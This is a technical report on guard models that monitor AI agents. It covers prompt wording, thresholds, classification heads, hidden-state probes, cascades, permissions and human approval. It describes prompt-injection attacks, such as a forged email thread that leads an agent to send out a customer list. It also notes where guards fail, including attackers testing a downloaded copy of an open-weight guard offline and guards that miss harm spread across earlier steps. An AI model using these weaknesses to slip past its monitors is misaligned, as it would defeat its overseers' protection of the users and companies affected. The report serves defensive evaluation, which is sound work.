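Two newer papers contain prompt wording that operators could reuse. *PROACT-Agent* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tells its labeling models that harm can come from the user's request or from what a tool returns, which should reduce misses on planted instructions. It also tells them to label a record unsafe only if it explicitly fits a listed category, which should reduce false alarms. *SingGuard-NSFA* puts untrusted text between fixed markers so that the guard treats any commands inside as material to judge. Otherwise, a malicious web page could instruct the guard to answer "safe". Neither paper tests its wording separately, so an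 operator should try it on a development set first.

### Moving the threshold

If a guard ranks records well but flags too few of them, lowering its threshold may be enough. *Agent Safety From Within* tuned the thresholds of three guards separately for each of six public benchmarks, using labelled records that were not in the test. Average macro-F1 rose from 38.4% to 54.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, from 52.2% to 60.9% for Llama Guard 3, and from 62.3% to 65.5% for AgentDoG, an open guard trained on agent records.

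Qwen3Guard gained most on TraceSafe, where it had flagged fewer than 1% of the faulty records. Its macro-F1 there rose from 34.7% to 64.9%. The new threshold made no difference on AgentDojo.

Changing the threshold cannot improve how well a guard ranks violations above safe items. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations while blocking 9% of safe items. On AgentDojo, it caught only 54% of planted instructions at almost the same false-alarm rate. Other models with calibrated scores and an AUC at least as high did better on the same material. If recall is still too low at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept, the guard needs training.

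### Adding a classification head

A language model represents each token in a text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer of the model revises. The last token's hidden state reflects the whole input. A classification head is a small network that takes this state and returns the probability of one kind of harm. Training changes the head but not the language model.

*SingGuard-NSFA*, which Ant Group published in July 2026, has five classification heads for requests and two for responses. They cover threats to agents, such as prompt injection, stolen information and tool misuse. Each head has one hidden layer of 64 units, so a head for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 260,000 parameters. An operator can add a category by training another head, without affecting the existing ones, and can set a stricter threshold for stolen passwords than for wasted computing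 time.

The guard comes in four sizes from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. With heads, it takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per item on one A100 graphics card, compared with 3.6 to 7.2 seconds when it writes out its reasoning. On requests, using heads lowers the largest model's F1 only slightly, from 97.0% with reasoning to 96.4%, but the heads are worse at naming the type of risk.

All four model sizes scored at least 94% on the team's own two tests. These tests follow the same list of risks as the training data, and two of the seven models that voted on the test labels also labelled the training data. On a third test, adapted from five public benchmarks, F1 was between 88.2% and 91.3%. This is better evidence but not fully independent, because the team kept only harmful items that fitted its own categories and used the same seven models to label them. Judging from the published figures, the largest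 model flagged about a third of the safe items in this test, compared with about 5% on the team's own requests. Items from security benchmarks may be harder than ordinary traffic, but an operator should measure how often the guard flags safe requests before relying on it.

The team also trained heads for Llama Guard 3, which is closer to what most operators would do. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and F1.

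| Test | F1, before and after | Harmful items caught, before and after | Safe items flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own requests | 67.7% → 85.2% | 52.5% → 94.1% | 2% → 23% |
| Team's own responses | 83.6% → 92.4% | 77.1% → 94.0% | 7% → 9% |
| Adapted public items | 82.3% → 85.3% | 87.0% → 97.3% | 51% → 64% |

The gain on responses is clear, since the guard caught 17 percentage points more of the harmful responses and raised few extra false alarms. The larger gain on requests, 17.6 points of F1, came with ten times as many false alarms. Lowering Llama Guard's threshold might have produced part of this gain, but the team did not test that. On the public items, the false-alarm rate rose by more than the catch rate. F1 still went up because two thirds of the items are harmful, so this result does not show that the heads made Llama Guard better at telling harmful items from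 safe ones.

Heads can also detect ordinary harmful content. With one extra head, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% on text requests, ahead of the proprietary GPT-5.1 and about a point behind the best model tested. The training and test data both came from an earlier paper by the same group. *SingGuard-NSFA* also reads only one message at a time, so it cannot detect harm that depends on earlier steps.

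### Fine-tuning on agent records

Fine-tuning changes the guard's own parameters, as in TS-Guard and WebAgentGuard. It can reduce both kinds of error, but mainly on records like those in the training data.

*AgentDoG* (2026) describes a guard that judges complete trajectories and identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could result. The accompanying test has 1,000 trajectories, about half of them unsafe. *ATBench* (2026) reports that this test is difficult for both general-purpose models and specialised guards, especially when they have to diagnose the risk in detail. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) adds versions of the test for two agents, OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex. According to *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), both keep the original task and main categories, and the Codex version covers code repositories, shell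 commands and approvals.

AgentDoG has had mixed results in other teams' tests. In *Agent Safety From Within*, the 4-billion-parameter version had a macro-F1 of 91.7% on R-Judge, a public set of agent records, but only 61.3% on ATBench, even though AgentDoG's developers made ATBench the same way as its training data. In the *SingGuard-NSFA* tests, AgentDoG 1.5 was the best outside guard on requests, with an F1 of 84.8%, but scored only 56.3% on responses. On the adapted public items, it caught 99.5% of the harmful ones but also flagged nearly three quarters of the safe ones, so an operator should tune its threshold before using it.

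Jia and colleagues train their guard on partial trajectories so that it can report harm before the agent finishes. They turn each recorded task into a series of examples: the request alone, then the request with the first step and its result, and so on. Four open models label each example, and a fifth settles disagreements. The team discards everything after the first unsafe point, so the guard learns when to stop the agent. In one comparison, training on complete trajectories lowered recall from 95.7% to 92.7%.

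The dataset has 155,780 partial trajectories in English and Chinese. The Chinese versions replace foreign services with local equivalents, such as Instagram with RedNote. The guard is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and training it took about 33 hours on one A100. The table shows selected results, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published scores.

| Guard | Access | Unsafe caught | Safe flagged | F1, English | F1, Chinese |
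|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROACT-Agent (7B) | Built on open weights, trained | 97.7% | 3% | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | Open weights, specialised | 92.2% | 9% | 89.7% | 92.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Open weights, prompted | 95.1% | 13% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Proprietary, prompted | 94.2% | 16% | 87.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | Proprietary, prompted | 98.3% | 22% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open weights, prompted | 95.7% | 23% | 82.6% | 91.5% |
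| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Open weights, specialised | 73.5% | 3% | 85.8% | 80.8% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | Open weights, specialised | 98.8% | 79% | 68.1% | 70.9% |

Kimi-K2.5, an open model, caught slightly more unsafe records than Gemini 3 Flash and raised fewer false alarms. But stronger proprietary models than Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Max were available by September 2026, when the paper appeared. DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 was nine points higher in Chinese than in English, which is a good reason to test a guard in every language the agent's users speak.

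Qwen3Guard's high score is surprising, since it missed nearly all the faults in TraceSafe. It may have scored well because about 98% of the dataset comes from AgentAlign and ToolSafety, where many tasks probably begin with an openly harmful request that a text guard can recognise. On records from the other two sources, R-Judge and ATBench, its F1 was only 71.4%.

Those two sources also provide a harder test of PROACT-Agent. When Jia and colleagues trained it only on AgentAlign and ToolSafety, it scored 91.5% on R-Judge and ATBench, compared with 72.3% for TS-Guard. It caught 93% of unsafe records in R-Judge and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones in ATBench. The records were new to the guard, but the same models had labelled them and the training data under the same rules. PROACT-Agent had therefore learned the labellers' standard, unlike Qwen3Guard and TS-Guard. No systematic human study has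 checked where the labels place the first unsafe step.

AgentDojo gives more independent evidence because its own software checks whether each attack succeeded. Across 10,439 attacks on an agent built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the guard reduced the success rate from 20.8% to 0.4%. It also stopped 7 of 97 harmless tasks, so the true rate of false positives could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 14%.

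PROACT-Agent checks the record after each tool result, before the agent chooses its next step. In the customer-list example, it could stop the task when the forged thread arrives. But if it missed the forgery, the agent would send the email before the next check. An operator could train a guard the same way on proposed tool calls, so that it could check the email before the agent sends it.

### Reading the model's internal states

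A guard normally gives its verdict in words, which it generates from its final layer. *Agent Safety From Within*, published in September 2026, finds that earlier layers can hold useful information that does not reach the verdict. On the pairs that differ only in a tool's definition, where the guards' verdicts had failed, a simple measurement of the guards' hidden states ranked the faulty record higher up to 94% of the time. In general-purpose models, the figure was up to 98%. Accuracy fell to 54% when the same edit was made to a tool that the agent never called. The hidden states therefore reflect a change in the relevant definition, which is weaker than detecting that the call is dangerous.

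The paper's method, TACIT, uses these states directly. Its simplest version is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

s = σ(u · x + c),

where x is the hidden state after rescaling, u the weights, c a constant and σ the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Unlike the heads in *SingGuard-NSFA*, the probe can read any layer and needs no safety-trained model underneath. For Qwen3-4B, layer 22 of 36 worked best. A refined version combines several layers.

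The table compares the refined version on Qwen3-4B with AgentDoG. The middle column shows TACIT's results on each benchmark when the team left that benchmark out of training.

| Benchmark | AgentDoG (4B), macro-F1 | TACIT, benchmark left out | TACIT, benchmark included |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 91.7% | 89.4% | 97.0% |
| ASSEBench | 79.4% | 84.3% | 89.8% |
| ATBench | 61.3% | 58.7% | 94.5% |
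| OpenAgentSafety | 49.3% | 57.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentDojo | 41.5% | 56.2% | 76.9% |
| TraceSafe | 43.3% | 48.3% | 86.5% |
| Average | 61.1% | 65.7% | 86.2% |

(The last column covers only the test portion of each benchmark, and the others cover all of it.)

Most of the improvement depends on having labelled records of the same kind as the test. On unfamiliar benchmarks, TACIT beats AgentDoG by an average of 4.6 points, and on TraceSafe, TACIT does about as well as random guessing. Tuning AgentDoG's threshold closes much of that gap but also requires labelled records. When built on Llama-3.1-8B, the simple probe averaged 58.3% on unfamiliar benchmarks, below AgentDoG as released.

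The training records also need to cover different kinds of harm. The measurement that detected faulty tool definitions was much worse at ranking openly harmful content, and the reverse was also true. A probe trained only on harmful requests will probably miss unauthorised payments.

The method compares well with full fine-tuning. The refined version scored two points higher than a fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and half a point lower than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B when trained on the same records, about 5,700 on average. Training the simple probe took 0.36 hours, compared with 2.11 hours for fine-tuning. TACIT returns a verdict in 40 milliseconds, while Qwen3Guard takes 215. An operator with a few thousand labelled records and someone who can write the software could reasonably try a probe before full fine-tuning.

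Customers of a proprietary model cannot normally do any of this, because the provider does not expose the model's hidden states. The agent can still be proprietary, since TACIT reads the hidden states of its own model while that model processes the agent's record. The main tests include no proprietary guard, so they do not measure how much of any accuracy gap the method closes.

### Steps the agent leaves undone

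Better training on forbidden actions may not help when the harm comes from something the agent failed to do. In ObligationBench, Feng and colleagues describe an agent that added a "Remember me" option to a web application. The feature passed its tests and none of the agent's actions was forbidden, but the agent never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login would keep working.

Such omissions may be common in programming work. On SusVibes, a security test for coding agents, an agent built on GLM-5.3 left out a necessary safety step in 57% of the runs that produced working code and included a forbidden action in 30%. A language model assigned these labels, so the exact shares are uncertain.

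Existing guards found almost none of the omissions in ObligationBench. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard found 5.6%, AgentDoG 1.5 found 1.8% and Llama Guard 3 found none. Changing a threshold would not solve this, because the guard has to name the missing step.

ObligationGuard was made by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 40,000 synthetic records. Fine-tuning raised the share of omissions the model detected from 15.3% to 57.5% and reduced the share of clean records it wrongly flagged from 26.7% to 10.8%. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the same data, went from detecting 0.6% of omissions to 49.9%. However, ObligationGuard gave a complete and correct list of omissions for only 22% of the records that had any.

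To generate the data, the team had a language model plan each task and the steps to leave undone, then write a record to match. Both the planning and the number of records affected recall. The same number of records generated without planning gave a recall of 45.4%, and a smaller set of 5,000 planned records gave 32.5%.

GPT-5.6-Sol generated the training data and the draft labels, and also judged whether each answer matched the labels, which is another reason ObligationBench may favour ObligationGuard. SusVibes provides separate evidence because its own tests check whether the finished code is secure. When the agent tried to finish, ObligationGuard sent it a list of missing steps, and the agent could continue working. The share of tasks completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, or from about 12 to 28 of 186.

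This guard runs at the end of a task, when the agent can still carry out a missing step, so the operator would need another guard to check actions before they happen.

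## Deciding what to deploy for an agent

A guard that checks every action can interrupt many tasks even if its error rate is small. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions to finish a job. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of safe actions and its errors are independent, it interrupts 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, of harmless tasks. A guard with a 0.2% false-alarm rate would look almost the same on a leaderboard but interrupt only 8% of them.

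The errors are rarely independent. An agent processing a folder of customer records may trigger the same false alarm on every file, so false alarms affect fewer tasks than the formula predicts but ruin the tasks they do affect. An operator should therefore count interrupted tasks in its own test and use the formula only for a first estimate.

A guard's miss rate over a whole task can also differ from its miss rate on each step. If an attack needs three harmful steps, the guard has three chances to catch it. With a recall of 0.80 on each step, the guard would catch at least one of them 99% of the time if its errors were independent. It has only one chance to catch the forged email thread attack, because reading the thread and opening the customer list are ordinary steps and only the final email is harmful.

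### Putting a price on the gap

If two guards have the same false-alarm rate, the cost of choosing the one with lower recall is

harmful actions per month × difference in recall × average loss from a miss.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a month, 100 of them harmful, and a hosted guard catches 5 percentage points more of the harmful ones than a self-hosted guard does. The self-hosted guard then lets through five more harmful actions a month. Those five cost $250 in total if each is a rude email that costs $50 to put right, but $250,000 if each is a leaked customer list that costs $50,000. Nobody knows these losses exactly, but they differ so much between the agent's tools that a rough figure for each tool is more useful than a precise average.

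The operator must weigh that sum against each guard's other drawbacks, starting with interruptions. Artificial Analysis concludes that no guardrail is best for everyone, because the choice depends on how much misses and needless refusals harm the product, and on how much delay and expense are acceptable.

Delays add up over a task, as false alarms do. A guard that takes two seconds per check, about what GPT-4o took in ToolSafe, adds 80 seconds to a 40-action task, while one that takes a tenth of a second adds four seconds. Published timings can make self-hosted guards look too fast compared with hosted ones. Artificial Analysis timed self-hosted guards on the machine that ran them but timed OpenAI's moderation service over its hosted connection, so only OpenAI's figure includes network delay. It also sent one request at a time, so its results don't show how long an agent would wait for a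 busy guard.

Whether a self-hosted guard saves money depends mostly on which hosted model the operator would otherwise use. If each check sends 10,000 tokens of trajectory, 100,000 checks a month use a billion tokens. PromptQL's *What Is Jev AI?* lists leading language models at $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens, so those checks would cost $200 to $10,000 a month before any charge for output. It lists Jev, a hosted model that returns only decisions, at $0.042, which brings the cost to $42. Self-hosted hardware costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so a self-hosted guard is unlikely to cost less than $42 a month but could easily cost less than $10,000.

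A Red Hat vice-president argues that buying model output from public clouds becomes too expensive at scale, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat AI updates target mounting cost, sovereignty worries*. Red Hat sells software for running models in-house, so it gains if customers agree. The argument is plausible for agents. They can make dozens of model calls in one task, according to Business Standard's *AI agents are changing how companies choose*, and a guard adds another call for every action it checks.

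A team whose data may not leave its premises cannot use a hosted guard, however high its recall. In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak argues more broadly that safety tools should run wherever their users' systems run and follow the users' own policy.

A hosted guard that works 99.9% of the time is still down for about 43 minutes a month, and the operator has to decide beforehand whether the agent stops or continues unguarded during an outage. Self-hosted guards fail too, but the operator controls the repair and can keep a spare.

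A provider may also change a hosted model without notice. A threshold that gave a false-alarm rate of 0.2% in the spring might give 1% in the autumn. An operator can detect this by rerunning a fixed set of labelled actions every week, which takes little effort once the set exists.

Open weights create a security risk because an attacker can download the same guard and look for its mistakes offline, unseen by the operator. *Persona Guardrail* reports some reassuring results for a guard that Uber runs on an open-weight model. Once Uber's automated attackers knew that a guard was there, knowing the exact model didn't help them further. A word-for-word copy of the guard's policy helped them most, but even then the guard blocked over 85% of the attacks written by the most capable attacking model. However, these attackers had only information about the model and several attempts at the guard, and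 could not practice without limit on a private copy. Fine-tuning the guard on private records would make a copy of the public model less useful to attackers.

### Why Uber hosts its own guard

Uber uses its guard to screen messages to and from customer-facing agents. The user waits for the guard twice, once before the agent starts and once before the reply appears, so Uber wanted 90% of calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. It first tried models served by OpenAI and Anthropic, but network and serving delays kept them from meeting that limit consistently. It then compared only open-weight models, because it could control where they ran, what hardware they used and how they reused earlier processing.

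| Model | Ordinary requests approved | Off-topic requests approved | Attacks approved | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |

The model Uber chose let through the largest share of attacks. Uber accepted this because the other models blocked more legitimate customers, and all but the smallest were also slower. That is a reasonable choice for an assistant that books rides, since nearly all its users are honest. An operator whose agent can move money might prefer Qwen3-VL-30B, which let through half as many attacks but took 55 milliseconds longer. Uber did not compare the two models at the same false-alarm rate, so they may differ mainly in strictness.

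Uber's decision is good evidence that control over serving can matter more than the accuracy gap. It doesn't show how large the gap was, because Uber's paper gives no accuracy figures for the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Much of the guard's speed comes from how Uber runs it. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and it outputs a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of the input is instructions and policy that stay the same between requests, so the servers process that part once and reuse the result. In a later test on one accelerator, 90% of calls finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds at loads of up to 50 requests a second, not counting network time.

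These conditions would be hard to match for a guard on tool calls, because trajectories are long and differ from task to task. Uber's system rejects any prompt over 4,096 tokens, which affects 2.1% of its traffic. TraceSafe has records of more than 22,000 characters, or very roughly 5,500 tokens, which the same limit would reject.

Uber's guard also does not check the agent's intermediate actions, so it would not stop the email in the customer-list example. Uber plans to add checks on tool calls, but its results so far do not show how well the chosen model would do on them.

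The most transferable finding is that a guard works better when its policy lists what the agent is allowed to do. On Uber's own test of 2,000 messages, the guard wrongly approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked when its prompt contained only a general description of the agent. That fell to 4.7% with a list of allowed tasks, revised once after a review of the errors, while the share of legitimate messages blocked stayed at about 3.6%. A list of forbidden tasks caught only 14.5% of off-topic messages, because nobody can list everything an agent is not for.

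The test labels follow the same list of what is allowed, which favours the guard that received the list. Still, the improvement persisted on messages Uber had not used to revise the list. An operator should write such a list before paying for a stronger model.

### Fast hosted guards and their open counterparts

Speed has been a weaker argument for self-hosting since September 2026, when the company TypeSafe released Jev, the first of several "decision models". A program sends such a model some data and a set of questions with fixed answer types, and the model returns answers with probabilities instead of text (Dubois, 2026, *Routing Agents with Jev and Laya*). PromptQL, which uses Jev in its own product, reports that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds.

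Smith (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that Microsoft has released a competitor to Jev, and warns that a fast wrong decision is no progress, so calibration matters. When a calibrated model gives a probability of 90%, it is right about 90% of the time. Operators can also use these probabilities to set the guard's threshold, which they can't do with the bare labels that most hosted language models return.

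PromptQL also says that Jev cannot handle multi-step reasoning. It might recognise a dangerous command immediately but fail to connect an outgoing email with a suspicious thread the agent read ten steps earlier.

The best evidence on how these hosted models compare with open ones comes from the email security company Abnormal. In *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, it tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails modelled on difficult real cases. The models included 34 open decision models that Abnormal ran itself, as well as Jev and OpenAI's hosted Decisions API. Abnormal set each model's threshold so that 99% of its flags were correct, then measured how many attacks it caught. Every open model caught only a small fraction of the attacks. OpenAI's service caught most of the attacks that a far more expensive language model caught.

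This result is a serious warning for anyone planning to use a small open decision model where false alarms must be rare. But the test was small, and its measure allows only one mistake per 100 flagged emails, so two or three oddly worded legitimate emails near the top of a model's ranking can ruin its result. Such emails are unlikely to have ruined the results of all 34 models. The open models tested were all decision models, so the result may not extend to large prompted models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It may not extend to agents either, because an email arrives complete, whereas an agent's action may make sense only with its history.

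*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), published by Red Hat, is closer to the choice an operator faces. It compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety, cost and delay. Red Hat has a commercial interest in the outcome because its platform for running AI in-house includes guardrail software. Before relying on the comparison, an operator should check whether Jev and the guardrails worked from the same policy and whether Red Hat tuned both, then repeat the test on its own agent's actions.

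Open counterparts now make switching easier. Dubois describes Laya, an open-source decision model that anyone can host and that accepts nearly the same requests as Jev. *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (Zentropi, 2026) describes an open-weight safety model that also uses Jev's request format and runs either on the customer's hardware or through Zentropi's service. An operator could normally use a hosted guard and send requests to a self-hosted one during an outage. The two would need separate thresholds, though, because a score of 0.8 may correspond to very different false-alarm rates in the two models.

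### Four ways to arrange the guards

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted guard only | Data stays inside, and the model changes only when the operator changes it | Accuracy depends on what the hardware can run and how well the operator has tuned it | Sensitive data or very frequent checks |
| Hosted guard only | Access to the strongest models without buying hardware | Every trajectory leaves the premises, and an outage stops the checks | Low volumes of data that may leave |
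| Cascade | Few false alarms and few calls to the expensive guard | The second guard never receives what the first one misses | High volumes with mostly routine actions |
| Either guard with fixed permissions and human approval | Protection that does not depend on the guard recognising the harm | Someone has to write the rules and answer the requests | Actions that can do serious or permanent damage |

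In October 2026, ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools, published *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026). The guide gives four questions for selecting a model: how accurate it is on the operator's policy, what it costs at the operator's scale, how fast it is, and how easily the operator can adjust it when the policy changes. The second half covers routing, including when to pass items from a small model to a larger one, how to set thresholds, and when a single model is better.

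These are sensible questions, and starting with the operator's own policy helps prevent choosing a model by its leaderboard rank. However, ROOST wrote the guide with Musubi and published it to mark the launch of Musubi's model, PolicyLM. Its featured use is live chat, where a missed message usually does limited harm. For an agent, the operator has to add a fifth question about what happens if the guard misses this particular action.

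### How the errors combine in a cascade

Take a self-hosted guard with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. It screens every action and passes those it flags to a hosted guard with a recall of 0.92 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03. The software blocks an action only if both guards flag it. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

recall = 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874

false-alarm rate = 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003.

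Applied to 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, this gives the following results.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped | False alarms | Actions sent to the hosted guard | Harmless 40-action tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guard only | 95 | 9,990 | 0 | 99% |
| Hosted guard only | 92 | 2,997 | 100,000 | 70% |
| Cascade | 87 | 300 | 10,085 | 11% |

The cascade stops fewer harmful actions than either guard alone, but it raises a tenth as many false alarms as the hosted guard alone and calls that guard a tenth as often. The first guard is impractical alone at this threshold because it would interrupt nearly every task. In the cascade, it must miss very little because the hosted guard doesn't check the actions it allows. The later stages of Claude Code's auto mode make the same tradeoff, removing most false alarms but adding misses.

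The false-alarm figure is the least reliable part of this calculation. The only safe actions that reach the hosted guard are those the first guard wrongly flagged, such as an engineer fetching a stored password for a good reason. The hosted guard will wrongly flag many of them too. If it flags 10% of them instead of 3%, the cascade's false-alarm rate is 1% and it interrupts a third of harmless tasks. In the worst case, the first guard also flags every safe action that the hosted guard would wrongly flag. The combined rate is then 3%, ten times the estimate, and the cascade interrupts as many tasks as the hosted guard would alone.

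Shared errors have a smaller effect on recall, and they improve it. An action that both guards miss counts as only one miss for the cascade, so the more their misses overlap, the closer the combined recall gets to the hosted guard's 0.92. If their misses never overlap, the combined recall is 0.87, so the estimate of 0.874 is close to the worst case.

The effects reverse if the software blocks an action when either guard flags it. If the guards' errors were independent, recall would rise to 0.996 and the false-alarm rate to 0.127. Shared misses would pull recall down towards 0.95, so two guards with similar training would make a poor pair even if each scored well separately.

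An operator cannot tell from any published pair of scores how much the guards' errors overlap. The operator can solve this by running the whole cascade on its own labelled actions and measuring the output as if it came from a single guard.

A cascade saves money and time but does much less for privacy. The first guard escalates only a tenth of actions to the hosted one. If the first guard takes 40 milliseconds and the hosted one two seconds, the average delay is about a quarter of a second, although an escalated action waits for both. If a task has 40 actions and each is flagged independently, 99% of tasks would still send at least one record to the provider. The actions most likely to be escalated are those involving passwords, payments and customer data.

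Operators who cannot allow that can use a larger open-weight model as the second guard. Guards that reason in writing produce hundreds of extra tokens per decision, which makes them slow or expensive to run on everything (ROOST, 2026), but they are easier to justify on a tenth of the actions. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for subtle subjects where a good, explainable label matters more than speed, so it is well suited to be the second guard.

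### Retries, permissions and people

As in ToolSafe, what the software does with a guard's verdict can matter as much as the guard's accuracy. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents on 580 tasks in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. Adding guardrails raised the agents' scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points. In the paper's results, these are gains over no defence, although its introduction reads as if they were gains over safety instructions in the agent's prompt. Instructions alone raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points, only 2.2 points less than guardrails did.

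In their experiments, Naik and colleagues used three guardrail checks that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a proprietary model, although they describe the guardrails as rule-based and lightweight. One checks a tool call's arguments, another looks for tools the agent should have used but skipped, and the third looks for irrelevant or repeated calls. If any of them finds a fault, the agent receives an explanation and may try again up to twice. After that, the software blocks the call, alerts a person and gives them the full history.

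With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, this turned 30 of 151 failed tasks into successes and wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 tasks that had succeeded. This is far more convincing evidence than OSGuard's, where a guard changed three of 45 outcomes. But the benchmark mostly measures whether the agent did its job correctly. Nearly half of Claude Opus 4.5's failures were missing tool calls, and reminding an agent to check a calendar improves the score without preventing any harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored the results, so the guardrails may have steered agents towards outputs it would score highly.

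The experiment supports giving an agent reasons and a limited number of retries before calling a person. It included no open-weight guards, so it does not show whether this approach requires a hosted guard.

Fixed permissions, by contrast, do not require anyone to recognise an attack. The company could set its email tool to refuse any attachment from the customer database unless the recipient is on an approved list. The forged thread would then fail however convincing it was. In *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, Red Hat explains that its guardrail software can check the contents of a tool call without generating a reply. An operator can therefore put a guard at the same point as such a rule.

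Good fixed rules can make up for a large accuracy gap between guard models. Suppose a self-hosted guard misses 15% of harmful actions and a hosted one misses 8%. If fixed rules stop 70% of what the self-hosted guard misses, only 4.5% of harmful actions get through, compared with 8% for the hosted guard without rules. The 70% is invented, and the real figure depends on how much of the possible harm follows a fixed pattern that a rule can match. Still, an afternoon spent setting permissions may well stop more harmful actions than switching models.

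Human approval covers cases that no rule describes, if people get few enough requests to read each one properly. Someone asked to approve two of a task's 40 actions can check details such as a message's recipient and attachment.

### Choosing by severity and reversibility

An operator can sort its agent's actions by how much harm each could do and how easy each is to undo. The sorting should account for the arguments as well as the tool, since emails to a colleague and to a stranger use the same function.

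| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Drafting a reply or renaming a file: allow it, keep a log and inspect a sample | A routine email to a known contact: use a guard with a very low false-alarm rate |
| **Serious harm** | Changing who can open a shared folder: use a stricter guard, return its reasons and call a person after two failed retries | Sending customer data outside or paying a new account: apply a fixed rule and require human approval, even if the guard allows it |

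Before choosing a guard, the operator should remove tools and permissions that the agent does not need, because this also removes the errors that involve them.

The next step is to decide what share of harmless tasks the guards may interrupt, then convert that into a false-alarm rate per action. To interrupt no more than 5% of harmless 40-action tasks, a guard that checks every action needs a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.13%. If the guard skips 30 actions that are minor and easy to undo, the limit rises to about 0.5%. This allows a lower threshold, and therefore higher recall, on the riskier actions.

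The operator can then compare the recall of the available guards at that rate, separately for each cell of the table, and estimate what the difference is worth in money. If the data cannot leave the operator's systems, the operator can use only self-hosted guards, and a large gap in recall is a reason to tighten permissions or ask for approval more often. If the data can leave, a hosted guard is worth using where it prevents more loss than its fees, delays and outages cause. A cascade makes sense once checking every action with the better guard becomes too slow or too expensive.

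During an outage, minor actions that are easy to undo can continue as long as they are logged. Actions that could do serious and permanent harm should wait, because a delayed payment usually costs less than a stolen one.

Uber's procedure for introducing a change is worth copying for any of these arrangements. A new policy first runs in shadow mode, where it judges a sample of real traffic without blocking anything. People review cases where it disagrees with the current policy, since either one may be wrong. If the new policy passes, Uber enforces it on a limited share of traffic before making it the active policy, and keeps the old version ready in case something goes wrong.
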